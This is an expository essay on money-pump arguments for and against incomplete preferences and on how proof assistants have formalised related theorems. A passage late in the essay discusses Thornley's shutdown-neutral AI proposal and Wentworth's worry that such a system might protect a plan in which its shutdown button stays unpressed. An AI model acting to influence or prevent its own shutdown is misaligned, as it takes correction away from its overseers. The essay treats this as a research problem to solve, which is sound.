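If a tree contains chance nodes, the file has to specify how the woman ranks gambles over fruit that she can't compare. A rule that looks harmless can make her exploitable. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) consider the rule of preferring one gamble to another if the first gives a better result in some event and a worse result in none. Suppose that red, blue and green cards are equally likely.

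| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | A-minus |
| G₂ | A-minus | apple | orange |
| G₃ | orange | A-minus | apple |

These gambles work like the coffee drinker's in the section on trades, but with incomparability in place of indifference. G₁ is better than G₂ on a red card and incomparable with it on the others, so by this rule she prefers G₁ to G₂. Likewise, she prefers G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁.

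Petersen avoids this by representing her with a set of utility functions. She finds one gamble at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected value. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same fruit, so every function gives them the same expected value and she is indifferent between them. The theorems about chance therefore cover agents who rank gambles this way, not every agent with a preferential gap between an apple and an orange.

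### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

*Money-Pump Arguments* defends separability, so the agents it describes can't use the remembering rule. But separability alone gives only a permitting pump, in which the woman might still end up with the apple. The argument needs more premises to conclude that her preferences are irrational.

The pump starts only if the agent's preferential gap between apple and orange is insensitive to souring, meaning that the gap remains when one of the options is made a cent worse. Gustafsson's stipulation about gaps guarantees this, but the theorem then covers only gaps with this property.

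The pattern in someone's choices doesn't prove that they have a gap. The coffee drinker's choices among one, two and three lumps follow the same pattern as the woman's, but the coffee drinker is indifferent where the woman has a gap. To infer a gap, you have to assume that indifference is transitive. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact conditions under which small changes of this kind reveal incompleteness, and concludes that the changes need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

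The woman's plan of swapping twice breaks the rule against paying for what you could have kept, but a forgetful agent is still permitted to make each swap. A contradiction follows only if an irrational plan must contain at least one irrational move.

Thornley's agent can accept this link between plans and moves and still escape if she rejects separability. A man who has promised to phone his mother this weekend may skip Saturday, and skipping Sunday is a mistake only if he did. In the same way, the woman's mistake is taking A-minus after she has given up the apple. Separability rules out this answer because it requires her second choice to be permissible or not regardless of what she did before.

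**Precaution.** Gustafsson's forcing version of the money pump needs a reason for the agent to avoid a risk that she creates herself. His rule is roughly that an agent shouldn't go on to a later choice if she might rationally end up worse off than by stopping and can't rationally end up better off.

In the Single-Souring Money Pump, this rule protects her. Going on might lead to A-minus, which is worse than the apple, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the apple, so she keeps it. But in a longer tree, the same rule can force her to pay. Suppose she holds the apple and someone makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

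1. the apple less one cent
2. the apple less two cents
3. the orange
4. the orange less one cent

If she refuses them all, she keeps the apple and pays nothing. Assume that a cent or two on either fruit never closes the gap, which is more than Gustafsson's stipulation requires. If she is forgetful and cautious, she reasons from the end:

- Fourth offer: she can't compare the soured orange with the apple, so she might take either.
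- Third offer: going on could leave her with the soured orange, which is worse than the orange, and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the orange. She takes the orange.
- Second offer: going on leads to the orange, which she can't compare with the apple less two cents, so she might do either.
- First offer: going on could leave her with the apple less two cents or with the orange. The first is worse than the apple less one cent, and the orange isn't better. She pays the cent.

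Every course open to her now ends in a loss, although all she had to do was say no four times.

The argument is weakest at the third offer, where she treats her own next decision as outside her control. If she wants to avoid the soured orange, she can refuse it. The remembering rule would require her to, because by then she has turned down an unsoured orange. She can therefore continue safely, with the apple still available, and nothing forces her to pay at the first offer. Precaution makes sense for an agent that can't rely on itself to make a choice that all its preferences allow, but it is harder to see why an agent that can should pay for protection.

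Francis and Gustafsson acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences. They cite a newer paper by Gustafsson, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, in *Theory and Decision*. Petersen lists a paper of his own in the same journal, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

### The dominated strategy in *Why Not Subagents?*

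John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that incomplete preferences make an agent play a dominated strategy. Their example is someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom and has no preference between anchovy and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete, and point out that no utility function can represent them. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni must have higher utility than mushroom.

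(If strict preference is transitive, strong incompleteness is the same thing as a failure of negative transitivity, the condition for safety under the not-worse rule in the section on trades.)

A case with one coin toss shows how the dominated strategy can arise. The coin decides whether a man gets a mushroom pizza or an anchovy pizza. If he gets mushroom, someone offers to swap it for anchovy. If he gets anchovy, someone offers to swap it for pepperoni. He can accept or refuse each offer, so he has four plans.

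| Plan | Heads | Tails | Complete ranking that makes the plan best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | mushroom | anchovy | none |
| Accept only the anchovy | anchovy | anchovy | anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |
| Accept only the pepperoni | mushroom | pepperoni | pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Accept both swaps | anchovy | pepperoni | pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |

If he trades only when he strictly prefers the new pizza, he refuses both swaps and has an even chance of mushroom or anchovy. Accepting both would give him an even chance of pepperoni or anchovy, which differs only in replacing mushroom with pepperoni.

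Thornley's policy doesn't help the agent here. Whichever way the coin lands, he doesn't prefer the pizza he turned down to the one he keeps. But he has passed up a better gamble, which he could see only by looking at both branches together. Dynamic Strong Maximality compares plans as gambles, so it forbids refusing both swaps and permits the other three plans. Petersen replies to Wentworth and Lorell that they have assumed a way of choosing that leaves the agent open to missed gains. The problem therefore comes from the habit of refusing swaps, which an agent can drop without giving up its preferential gap.

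Even with that habit, whether the man has lost depends on the definition of Loss. He hasn't paid for anything he could have kept, because refusing both swaps is the same as walking away. He has lost only if Loss includes missing a better alternative and accepting both swaps is better than refusing both.

Someone might deny that accepting both is better, because he has no preference between the results however the coin lands. If it lands heads, accepting both gives him anchovy instead of mushroom, and if it lands tails, pepperoni instead of anchovy. Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this reply Statewise Maximality: if, however things turn out, you may have no preference for one gamble's result over another's, you may also have no preference for the first gamble over the second. They argue against it using cases structured like the pizza example.

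Their argument relies on coin-flip indifference. You are coin-flip indifferent between X and Y if you don't care which goes with heads and which with tails. They assume this holds whenever X is at least as good as Y in every respect you care about, because you then don't have to weigh one respect against another. So the man is coin-flip indifferent between mushroom and a burnt pizza, and between a burnt pizza and anchovy. To show that he is also coin-flip indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, they use three equally likely events.

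| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | mushroom | anchovy | burnt |
| G₂ | burnt | anchovy | mushroom |
| G₃ | anchovy | burnt | mushroom |
| G₄ | anchovy | mushroom | burnt |

Each gamble differs from the next only by swapping the burnt pizza with one of the others. The Sure-Thing Principle lets you ignore events where two gambles give the same result, so he is indifferent at every step. By transitivity, he is indifferent between G₁ and G₄. These gambles differ only in which event gives mushroom and which gives anchovy, so he is also coin-flip indifferent between mushroom and anchovy. Refusing both swaps is therefore exactly as good as getting anchovy on heads and mushroom on tails. Accepting both swaps is better than that because it replaces the mushroom with pepperoni.

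The argument is persuasive, but the Sure-Thing Principle is a counterpart of independence, and Gustafsson's money pump for independence assumes complete preferences. An argument that uses independence to show that an agent with a preferential gap plays a dominated strategy therefore can't rely on that pump to justify independence. A proof file can take independence as a hypothesis, so that readers can see that the argument for completeness depends on it.

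### Does the agent end up with complete preferences?

In the pizza example, every plan that Dynamic Strong Maximality permits is best under some complete ranking, and the plan it forbids isn't best under any. This is close to an objection Wentworth raised against Petersen, that the agent picks one of the permitted plans at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. The preferential gap remains in the definition, but an observer wouldn't see it in the agent's behavior.

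Petersen replied that what an agent may choose is different from what it does choose. He compared the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, you can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to go the other way. If the mule faces the same choice tomorrow, it may pick the other option.

They are discussing different claims, and the difference shows up in the order of the quantifiers. Let `Full R` contain the complete and transitive preferences that agree with every preference in R. The claim that the agent behaves as if its preferences were complete could be either of these:

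`∀ T ∈ O, ∀ c ∈ C R T, ∃ R' ∈ Full R, c ∈ C R' T`

`∃ R' ∈ Full R, ∀ T ∈ O, C R T = C R' T`

The upper formula lets the complete ranking depend on the tree and on what the agent did in it. The formula is true if R is transitive, C is Petersen's rule, and the trees are finite and have no chance nodes. Suppose the agent ends with x. It does not strictly prefer any result it could have reached to x, so we can rank x at least as high as all those results without creating a cycle that contains a strict preference. The result of Bossert and Suzumura in the section on trades then lets us complete the ranking, and x is a best choice under it.

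The lower formula requires one complete ranking to match everything the agent may do in every tree. It is false for the woman because the ranking would have to place the orange equal to each version of the apple, and so place the two versions equal to each other, but she never takes A-minus over the apple. The person with the egg and the album seemed to violate transitivity for the same reason.

So Wentworth is right that you can never detect the gap from a single run in these trees, and Petersen is right that no complete ranking describes the agent. For predicting what the agent will do next, the lower formula matters more. Suppose the woman chooses first between an apple and an orange with a cent attached, then between an apple with a cent attached and a plain orange, and keeps both choices. She first takes the orange with the cent. If you conclude that she was indifferent, you will infer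 that she prefers a plain apple to a plain orange, and predict that she will take the apple with the cent next. But Petersen's rule also permits her to take the plain orange.

With gambles, even the upper formula can fail. Suppose a woman can't compare an apple, an orange and a pear, but prefers a coin toss between the apple and the orange to the pear. If her only options are the three fruits, Petersen's rule permits the pear. An expected-utility maximiser with that preference would have to prefer the apple or the orange to the pear, so it would never take the pear. The difference disappears if she can also toss a coin between the apple and the orange, because the rule then excludes the pear.

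The dispute matters for Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown. He wants such a system to have preferential gaps between outcomes that differ in when someone shuts it down, so that it has no reason to spend resources on influencing the shutdown button. Wentworth worried that the system would settle on a plan in which the button stays unpressed and then act to protect that plan. Petersen agreed that having several permissible plans isn't enough to prevent this, but said Thornley's proposal adds other requirements to deal with it.

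Another participant gave a sharper example, in which an agent holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A-plus, a slightly better version of A. The agent has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two. If it foresees both swaps, it can't keep A without missing a sure gain, so it has to accept B at the first step. If nobody presses the button in A and A-plus but somebody does in B, the gap hasn't stopped the agent from influencing whether the button is pressed. Petersen answered that the agent may end with either B or A-plus and has no reason to favour one over the other. He is right about the final outcomes, but his rule still forbids the agent from keeping A.

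One participant suggested that if an agent with complete preferences could have made the same choices, designers might as well build that agent. This would suit someone who only wants to avoid losses, but not Thornley, because on Petersen's account such an agent would strictly prefer some shutdown times to others and could then have a reason to manipulate the button.

### When new options appear

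Preferences can also fill in over time when the agent meets options that it hadn't considered. Suppose the woman gives up her apple for an orange and thinks that this is the end of the matter. Then someone offers her A-minus for the orange. If she remembers the apple, she has to refuse. She will now reliably take the orange over A-minus, although she still can't compare them. Petersen calls this trammelling, and his later propositions put limits on it for trees without chance events:

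- If the new branches lead only to results that she already had in view, her choice among the results she originally allowed herself stays as open as before.
- If her preferences are transitive and the new branches lead to new results, she can still choose freely among options that she can't compare with each other, provided that she strictly prefers nothing else to any of them.
- If comparability is also transitive, the results divide into classes. Everything within a class is comparable, and nothing in one class is comparable with anything in another. The best options in each class stay open to her, however many choices she has already made.

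The woman's options fall into two classes, the apple at different prices and the orange at different prices. She will always be free to choose between the best apple and the best orange, but she may lose her freedom to choose between the orange and a soured apple. Because there are only two classes, the guarantee may cover only two options, so she could lose nearly all her other preferential gaps in practice.

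According to Thornley, an agent following his policy has preferences that are complete for practical purposes only when, for every pair of options it can't compare, it has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the two. How soon that happens depends on which offers the agent receives, so a theorem about the timing needs both the set O of possible trees and an assumption about the order in which they arrive.

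## What proof assistants have checked so far

Proof assistants have not checked most of the arguments in the last few sections. They have checked several closely related results: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in two systems, part of a representation theorem for options with several attributes, and a theorem about bets that guarantee a profit. None of these results fills all five blanks in the coherence formula, and they leave different ones empty.

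### The utility theorem in Isabelle

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, prove the theorem in Isabelle, in a development that first appeared in 2018. They assume that there are finitely many outcomes and at least one. With `P` for the set of lotteries over these outcomes and `R` for the agent's preference relation, their theorem is

```
rational_preference P R ∧ independent_vnm P R ∧ continuous_vnm P R
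  ⟷ (∃u. ordinal_utility P R (λx. measure_pmf.expectation x u))
```

The first condition, `rational_preference`, combines completeness and transitivity. The right-hand side is the expected-utility representation from the first section, with `u` as the utility function.

The axioms here are conditions that `R` may or may not satisfy, so the theorem implies that no utility function represents the preferences of someone who breaks them. Examples are the woman who can't compare an apple with an orange and the professor whose preferences form a cycle. In the formula's first two blanks, K contains every relation on lotteries and X is the list of axioms. But lacking a utility function isn't a loss, and the file doesn't model any trades.

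Parsert and Kaliszyk add their assumptions in stages, so a reader can see which assumptions each result needs. For example, they prove without assuming continuity that a higher chance of the better of two lotteries is always preferable, so this result applies to the candy lover from the first section, who violates only continuity. They assume completeness from the first stage, so the file has no comparable result for agents with preferential gaps.

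Under their continuity axiom, if p is at least as good as q and q is at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. The mixture may put all its weight on p. If p and q are both the car and r is the bicycle, "the car for certain" satisfies the axiom, which avoids the slip in Li's continuity axiom described in the first section. The axiom needs mixtures with a weight of 0 or 1 when q is exactly as good as p or exactly as good as r, but Li compares the two versions and counts the exclusion of these mixtures as an advantage of the Lean one.

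### The utility theorem in Lean

Li's formalisation builds the axioms into the type of preferences. An object of type `PrefRel X` consists of a relation `pref` and proofs that it has five properties: `complete`, `transitive`, `continuity`, `independence` and `indep_indiff`, which is independence for indifferent lotteries. Nobody can build such an object for the woman with the gap, because her relation isn't complete, or for the professor, because his isn't transitive.

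This is harmless in a theorem about agents who obey the axioms. But a coherence theorem is about agents who violate them, so it would be only vacuously true if we stated it for `PrefRel`.

Li motivates transitivity with money pumps, explaining that cyclic preferences would let someone lead the agent through trades that each look good but together leave it worse off. The formal definitions contain no trades, fees or losses, so this argument appears only in the prose, and the kernel can't check it.

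The proof shows where completeness matters. In Li's example, someone prefers a holiday in Paris to one in Rome, and Rome to a remote village. To give Rome a utility, the proof considers gambles between Paris and the village, and finds the lowest chance of Paris above which the gamble is strictly better than Rome. It shows that at this point neither the gamble nor Rome is strictly better, then uses completeness to conclude that the person is indifferent. But someone could prefer the gamble when the chance of Paris is above 80%, prefer Rome when it is below 60%, and not rank the two in between. The proof can't conclude that this person is indifferent, and no single number is the utility of Rome.

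The two developments also state independence differently. The Isabelle axiom is an equivalence: p is at least as good as q if and only if the same is true after you mix both with r. Li has one axiom for strict preference and one for indifference, and proves that together they amount to the equivalence. The proof considers three cases: p is better, q is better, or the agent is indifferent. If preferences are incomplete, there is a fourth case, in which the agent can't compare p and q. Suppose a man can't compare an apple with an orange, but prefers a 1% chance of the apple to a 1% chance of the orange. He violates the Isabelle axiom but neither of Li's. Anyone who removes completeness from one of these files will therefore have to choose between the two versions of independence.

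Li's appendix follows the Lean code through the definition of the utility function and its basic properties. It then finishes the argument in prose, under a heading that labels this part an outline beyond the Lean snippet. To check whether Lean accepts the remaining steps, a reader has to build the code from the paper's linked repository.

A later part of the paper, on learning preferences from data, is less reliable. It defines a set of comparisons as consistent if no pair appears in both directions, and a comment describes this condition as "no cycles". The professor's three comparisons form a three-step cycle but still pass this test. The listing then declares as an axiom that any model that fits a non-empty, consistent set of comparisons has complete and transitive preferences.

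That axiom is false as written. A model in this listing has a utility function and a preference relation, and ranking by expected utility is only the default value of the relation, so a user can supply another. Suppose the data contain a single comparison, X over Y, and someone supplies the relation that holds between X and Y and between nothing else. The model fits the data. Its relation isn't complete, because it doesn't even hold between Y and itself, but the axiom implies that it is. Anyone who uses the axiom can therefore derive a contradiction, and from a contradiction they can prove anything. (If the relation always were the expected-utility ranking, no axiom would be needed, since any two numbers are comparable.)

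The utility theorem doesn't need this axiom, and `#print axioms` would list the axiom for any theorem that used it. In the same part of the paper, the function that should compute an agent's utilities from its preferences is a placeholder that returns zero for every outcome. Because of the slip in the continuity axiom, zero is correct for every agent that satisfies Li's axioms as printed.

### Scores for several attributes

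Li is also the first author of a larger Lean project about options with several attributes, such as the dean's contracts, which each have a title and a salary. An additive representation assigns a score to each title and each salary so that the professor prefers the contract with the higher total. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) formalises parts of Peter Wakker's theorem about when such scores exist and parts of a related theorem by Gerard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans about the shape of the scores. These are also representation theorems, and they assume that preferences are complete and transitive.

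Additive scores require a condition called double cancellation. Suppose the professor finds

- a full professorship at $5,000 at least as good as an associate professorship at $5,500, and
- an associate professorship at $4,500 at least as good as an assistant professorship at $5,000.

If his preferences come from scores, we can add the two inequalities. The scores for "associate" and "$5,000" appear on both sides and cancel, so a full professorship at $4,500 must be at least as good to him as an assistant professorship at $5,500.

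The main theorem, `wakker_IV_2_7`, takes as a hypothesis the hardest step, which is constructing the scores. For this theorem, `#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms, but Li and colleagues warn that the list doesn't cover hypotheses. Another of their theorems, about attitudes to uncertainty, states an equivalence but takes one of its two directions as a hypothesis.

**The false uniqueness condition.** The scores for a given set of preferences are not unique. Doubling every score, or adding 3 to the score of every title, leaves the ranking of contracts unchanged. The project has a theorem that any two sets of scores for the same preferences differ only by a common scale factor and a separate constant for each attribute.

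The first attempt at a proof used a false condition. It fixed a reference pair of values and required the difference between their scores to equal any given difference. Li and colleagues found the problem in the simplest model, in which both attributes are real numbers and the total is their sum. If the reference pair is 0 and 1, the difference is 1, so it can't also be 5. The corrected condition lets the pair vary, so for a difference of 5 you can choose 0 and 5.

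This is a good example of what formalisation can catch, since someone writing the proof on paper could easily have glossed over the choice of pair. But the false condition was the authors' own intermediate step, not an error in Wakker's book.

According to the abstract, the paper's main result is that the ordinal axioms (a complete and transitive order, restricted solvability, the Archimedean condition and tradeoff consistency) don't imply double cancellation. As evidence, the abstract names a countermodel that is supposed to satisfy all of these axioms but violate double cancellation.

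The countermodel satisfies double cancellation, the condition it was meant to violate. According to the paper, the countermodel's preferences have an additive representation, and a later section reports a proof that every preference with such a representation satisfies double cancellation.

The theorem named in the abstract instead states that the model has no "dense refined grid". A standard sequence is a series of values in equal steps, such as salaries that each improve on the last by the same amount. In the countermodel, such a sequence is an arithmetic progression like 0, 1, 2, 3, which has no term close to 1.5. The theorem is true but unrelated to double cancellation.

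Li and colleagues describe another model, with three attributes, that does violate double cancellation while satisfying independence for each single attribute, so this kind of independence doesn't imply double cancellation. To support the claim in the abstract, the model would also have to satisfy the rest of the ordinal axioms. The mistake is in the English description of one theorem, so the kernel may still have checked every proof in the project correctly.

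### A theorem about guaranteed profit

*Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities* (Doty, 2026) comes closer to filling the last gap because its Isabelle formalization models money. Traders in its market buy and sell tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true and nothing otherwise. The propositions can contain "and", "or" and "not".

An order is a record with two fields, `bet` (the proposition) and `price`. A strategy is a record with two lists of orders: `bids`, the tickets the trader buys, and `asks`, the tickets the trader sells. Each bid contributes the ticket's payout minus its price, and each ask contributes the price minus the payout. The strategy's payoff in a given state is the sum of these amounts.

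In Doty's example, proposition A is that the NASDAQ will go up 1% by Friday, and proposition B is that the S&P 500 will. The trader buys A at $0.40 and B at $0.50, and sells "A and B" at $0.30 and "A or B" at $0.70.

| State | Buy A | Buy B | Sell "A and B" | Sell "A or B" | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise | +$0.60 | +$0.50 | −$0.70 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |
| Only A | +$0.60 | −$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |
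| Only B | −$0.40 | +$0.50 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 | $0.10 |
| Neither | −$0.40 | −$0.50 | +$0.30 | +$0.70 | $0.10 |

The trader takes in $1.00 and spends $0.90, and the tickets bought always pay exactly as much as the tickets sold.

A state in the file is a function that assigns true or false to each proposition, subject to four conditions. Contradictions are false. Every theorem of the logic is true. If "φ implies ψ" and φ are both true, ψ is true. For every φ, either φ or its negation is true. The minimum payoff, π_min, is the lowest over all such states.

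These definitions settle several choices from the section on loss. The theorem assumes that the logic is consistent, which guarantees at least one state. A strategy has finitely many orders, so the lowest payoff always exists, and `SureLoss` and `UniformLoss` agree. The user's choice of logic determines both the states and the probability functions, so the two always match.

The central theorem is that π_min > 0 if and only if, for every probability function P,

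Σ P(ask) + total price of bids < Σ P(bid) + total price of asks,

where the sums run over the propositions the trader sells and buys. In the example, the inequality is

P(A and B) + P(A or B) + 0.90 < P(A) + P(B) + 1.00.

It holds for every P, because P(A) + P(B) always equals P(A and B) + P(A or B), which leaves 0.90 < 1.00.

An informal argument shows why the equivalence is true. Moving everything in the inequality to one side gives the strategy's expected payoff under P. If the payoff is positive in every state, its average is positive whatever the probabilities. Conversely, each state is an extreme probability function, which gives every proposition probability 1 or 0. An inequality that holds for all probability functions therefore holds for these, so the payoff is positive in every state. *Suppes' Theorem For Probability Logic* (Doty, 2023), an earlier Isabelle development, proves that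 simpler inequalities likewise hold for all probability functions exactly when they hold for those that take only the values 0 and 1.

A computer can search a third equivalent. Buying a ticket on A for $0.40 has the same payoff as selling a ticket on "not A" for $0.60, so we can treat every order as a sale. The worst state for the trader is the one where the most sold tickets pay out. Finding the largest number of formulas that can be true together is a standard problem called MaxSAT. In the example, the formulas are "not A", "not B", "A and B" and "A or B", and exactly two of them are true in every state. The trader takes in $2.10 for these four tickets and pays out at most $2, which again leaves a gain of $0.10.

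Doty's descriptions of arbitrage don't all match the central theorem. His introduction describes "pure arbitrage" as never losing and sometimes gaining, which is weak loss with gains and losses swapped. For the MaxSAT test, he advises checking that the minimum payoff is at least zero, which is true even of a strategy with no orders. The theorem requires a minimum payoff above zero. Someone who takes the other side of the bets on the coin that might land on its edge meets the first two standards but not the third.

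A companion theorem covers guaranteed losses. The woman who bought tickets on rain and on no rain at 60 cents each has two bids and no asks. By this theorem, she loses in every state if and only if P(rain) + P(no rain) < 1.20 for every P, which is true because the left side is always 1.

The theorem applies to the trader only once she holds both tickets. Doty stipulates that the market matches either all the orders in a strategy or none of them. If only the first two purchases in his example went through and neither index rose, the trader would lose 90 cents. The file also contains no agent, preferences or rule for accepting an offer. Prices come from an order book, and the file doesn't connect them to anyone's beliefs. To turn the theorem into a Dutch book argument, we would have to add an agent whose beliefs fix its prices, and the premise that it will accept bets together if it would accept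 each one alone. Doty doesn't claim to have made such an argument, and he writes that his main contribution isn't the thesis that rational agents' beliefs should obey probability theory.

### Sequences of trades

None of these developments contains a theorem about a sequence of trades. The representation theorems don't involve trades, and Doty's trader makes every trade in a single step, so foresight and commitment play no role.

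Someone may have checked a sequential money pump elsewhere. Li and colleagues report that they searched the main libraries for Lean, Coq, Isabelle and Mizar and found no earlier formalisation of Wakker's theorem. They were looking for additive representations, so their search is weak evidence about whether anyone has formalised a money pump.

Whoever first formalizes money pumps in a proof assistant will have to choose an acceptance rule and a definition of loss, and people disagree about both. The mathematics is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the results about chains of swaps in the section on trades are much easier to prove than the existence of a utility function.

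In the table, a dash means that the development defines nothing for that blank.

| Development | K (agents) | X (rule) | O (offers) | C (choice rule) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsert and Kaliszyk | every relation on lotteries over finitely many outcomes | completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, as conditions | – | – | – |
| Li | only relations that satisfy all the axioms | the same axioms (with the slip in continuity), inside the type | – | – | – |
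| Li and colleagues | complete and transitive preferences over options with several attributes | conditions for additive scores, as hypotheses | – | – | – |
| Doty | – | – | any finite lists of bids and asks, matched all at once | – | a negative payoff in every logically possible state |

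## Testing whether a formal statement assumes its conclusion

Lean's kernel can accept a proof of a coherence theorem even if a definition already assumes the conclusion. You can use seven checks to find out whether one does, or whether the theorem supports the claim people make in English.

| Check | Fault it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Exhibit an agent and a decision tree that meet the hypotheses | hypotheses that nobody can satisfy |
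| 2. Prove that the choice rule always allows something | "every course ends in loss" being true because there are no courses |
| 3. Prove that a plain expected-utility maximiser is safe and that a myopic agent with cyclic preferences isn't | a reversed inequality, or a definition of loss that covers everybody or nobody |
| 4. Unfold the definitions and compare the conclusion with the hypotheses | a conclusion that restates a hypothesis |
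| 5. Replace one definition at a time with one that the other side accepts | a definition that decides the dispute |
| 6. Drop each hypothesis in turn and build a countermodel | a hypothesis that does no work, or is stronger than it needs to be |
| 7. List the axioms and unproved gaps that the proof uses | a proof that relies on something outside the statement |

We can run them on a claim from the section on trades: an agent that accepts any swap not strictly worse is safe only if its preferences have a utility representation. With `Strict` and `Safe` as defined there, the statement is

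```
theorem safe_utility {α : Type} [Finite α] (R : α → α → Prop)
    (h : Safe R (fun x y => ¬ Strict R x y)) :
    ∃ u : α → ℝ, ∀ x y, Strict R x y ↔ u y < u x
```

There are finitely many options, and `u` is a utility function that ranks them.

### Whether the theorem covers anyone

Someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water meets the hypothesis, because no series of swaps she accepts can leave her worse off. We also want an agent without a utility function, since the theorem is meant to show that such agents lose. The woman who can't compare an apple with an orange has no utility function, and she loses by accepting the two swaps of the Single-Souring Money Pump. Both kinds of agent exist, so the statement passes this test.

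Careful people write definitions that fail this check, even though it looks trivial. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. One of its definitions required a polynomial to have an odd coefficient at every power of x. In Lean, the coefficients above a polynomial's degree are all zero, and zero is even, so no polynomial qualified.

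The choice rule passes too, because an agent that judges each swap alone always has an answer.

Nothing in this model is random, so an expected-utility maximiser simply ranks the options by a utility function. She never accepts a swap that lowers her utility, so she can't end with something worse than what she started with. The professor with cyclic preferences isn't safe, as the section on trades showed, so the statement passes this check as well. If the author had reversed `x` and `y` in the acceptance rule, the maximiser would be unsafe and we would notice.

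Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* test new definitions in much the same way, by proving short lemmas about how each definition should behave. These tests and other supporting lemmas make up 36.4% of the collection.

### What the definitions already contain

The section on trades showed that safety under this acceptance rule is the same as negative transitivity. With finitely many options, a utility function for strict preference exists exactly when that condition holds, so the hypothesis and the conclusion are equivalent.

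A formal statement assumes its conclusion if unfolding the definitions gives us the conclusion with nothing left to prove, as when someone defines `Exploitable` as "has a preferential gap". Equivalence alone isn't a fault, or we would have to reject every "if and only if" theorem. This statement passes because we still have to construct the utility function by counting how many options each option beats.

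But unfolding also shows that `R` appears in the theorem only inside `Strict`, so the theorem can't distinguish a gap from indifference. It treats the woman who can't compare the apple with the orange the same as someone who is indifferent between them. Defenders of preferential gaps think these two people may behave differently, and the file rules this out before the proof begins.

### Changing one definition at a time

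**The utility representation.** In the theorem, `u` has to match strict preference. If it had to match weak preference, as in the first section's definition, the last line would be `R x y ↔ u y ≤ u x` and the theorem would be false. Suppose a man's only options are tea and coffee, and he considers neither at least as good as the other. No swap leaves him with something he likes less, so he can't be exploited. But any utility function ranks one drink at least as high as the other, so the new last line would require him to weakly prefer that drink, which he doesn't.

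Gustafsson's stipulation repairs the theorem. It requires that if an agent can't compare two options, he also can't compare one of them with some slightly worse version of the other. The man's options must then include, say, a slightly worse tea that he still can't compare with coffee. He can trade tea for coffee and then coffee for the worse tea, so he is no longer safe from exploitation.

However, the repaired theorem fails the first check if the list of options is finite. The gap between the worse tea and the coffee must also remain after a souring, as must every later gap. At least one of the drinks therefore keeps getting worse, and a finite list must eventually repeat a version of that drink, which creates a cycle of strict preference. Under the theorem's hypotheses, an agent can have a gap only if it also has cyclic preferences, so the theorem no longer tests gaps by themselves.

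We can fix this by replacing `Finite` with `Countable`, which allows infinitely many options as long as we can list them. The proof barely changes. We give the nth option on the list a weight of 1/2ⁿ, and let u(x) be the total weight of the options that x beats.

Gustafsson counts a loss only when the agent ends with a souring of what it started with. The theorem still holds under this definition if we add his premise that whenever an agent prefers x to y, it also prefers some souring of x to y. An agent that has traded down from x to y will then accept that souring of x in exchange for y. This premise also requires an infinite list of options, for the same reason as the stipulation about gaps.

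Now suppose we change the acceptance rule so that the agent accepts only what it strictly prefers to what it holds, or only what it finds at least as good. Under either rule, the woman is safe but still has no utility function, so the theorem is false even with the premises about sourings. Both rules pass the first three checks, because they always give an answer, the expected-utility maximiser is safe, and the professor loses.

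Thornley's remembering rule doesn't even fit into the file. An acceptance rule here has the type `α → α → Prop`, so it receives only the option in hand and the option on offer. If we give it the list of everything the agent has held, it can refuse the soured apple because the woman once had the unsoured one. (The same rule would save the professor, but only by making him refuse B when he prefers it to C.)

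### Countermodels and axioms

After the change to `Countable`, the theorem has two hypotheses. If we drop the safety hypothesis, the woman is a countermodel, because the orange would need the same utility as both versions of the apple.

The theorem needs countability, though it never needed `Finite`. To see why, consider a jeweller who always prefers purer gold, and who prefers a bar with a certificate to an equally pure bar without one. Purity can be any real number between 0 and 1. The jeweller's ranking has no gaps or cycles, so he is safe. But at each level of purity, a utility function would have to leave an interval between the values of the two bars. These intervals can't overlap, and each contains a fraction, so every level of purity would need its own fraction. We can list all the fractions but not all the real numbers between 0 and 1, so there aren't enough fractions and no utility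 function exists.

The statement of Erdős Problem 124 in *Formal Conjectures* accidentally included an unneeded hypothesis, and Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the statement without using it. Countermodels also need checking, since the one that Li and colleagues presented for Wakker's theorem satisfies the condition it was supposed to violate.

A proof of `safe_utility` along these lines needs no declared axioms, so `#print axioms` should list nothing beyond Lean's three standard ones. If you don't trust the person or system that wrote the proof, you can also use Comparator. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses it to judge AI attempts at 68 open problems. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, replays the proof through the kernel, and checks that the theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in a trusted copy.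 This stops a submission from redefining `Safe`, but it doesn't help if `Safe` is wrong in the trusted copy. Bloom therefore personally reviewed each statement that an AI pipeline had written for the benchmark.

### When a definition settles the dispute

Of the seven checks, `safe_utility` fails only the fifth, because of its acceptance rule. A definition settles the dispute by stipulation if replacing it with one acceptable to the other side reverses the result and the theorem contains no argument for the original. The acceptance rule meets both conditions, but the definition of loss doesn't, because the theorem still holds when that definition is replaced.

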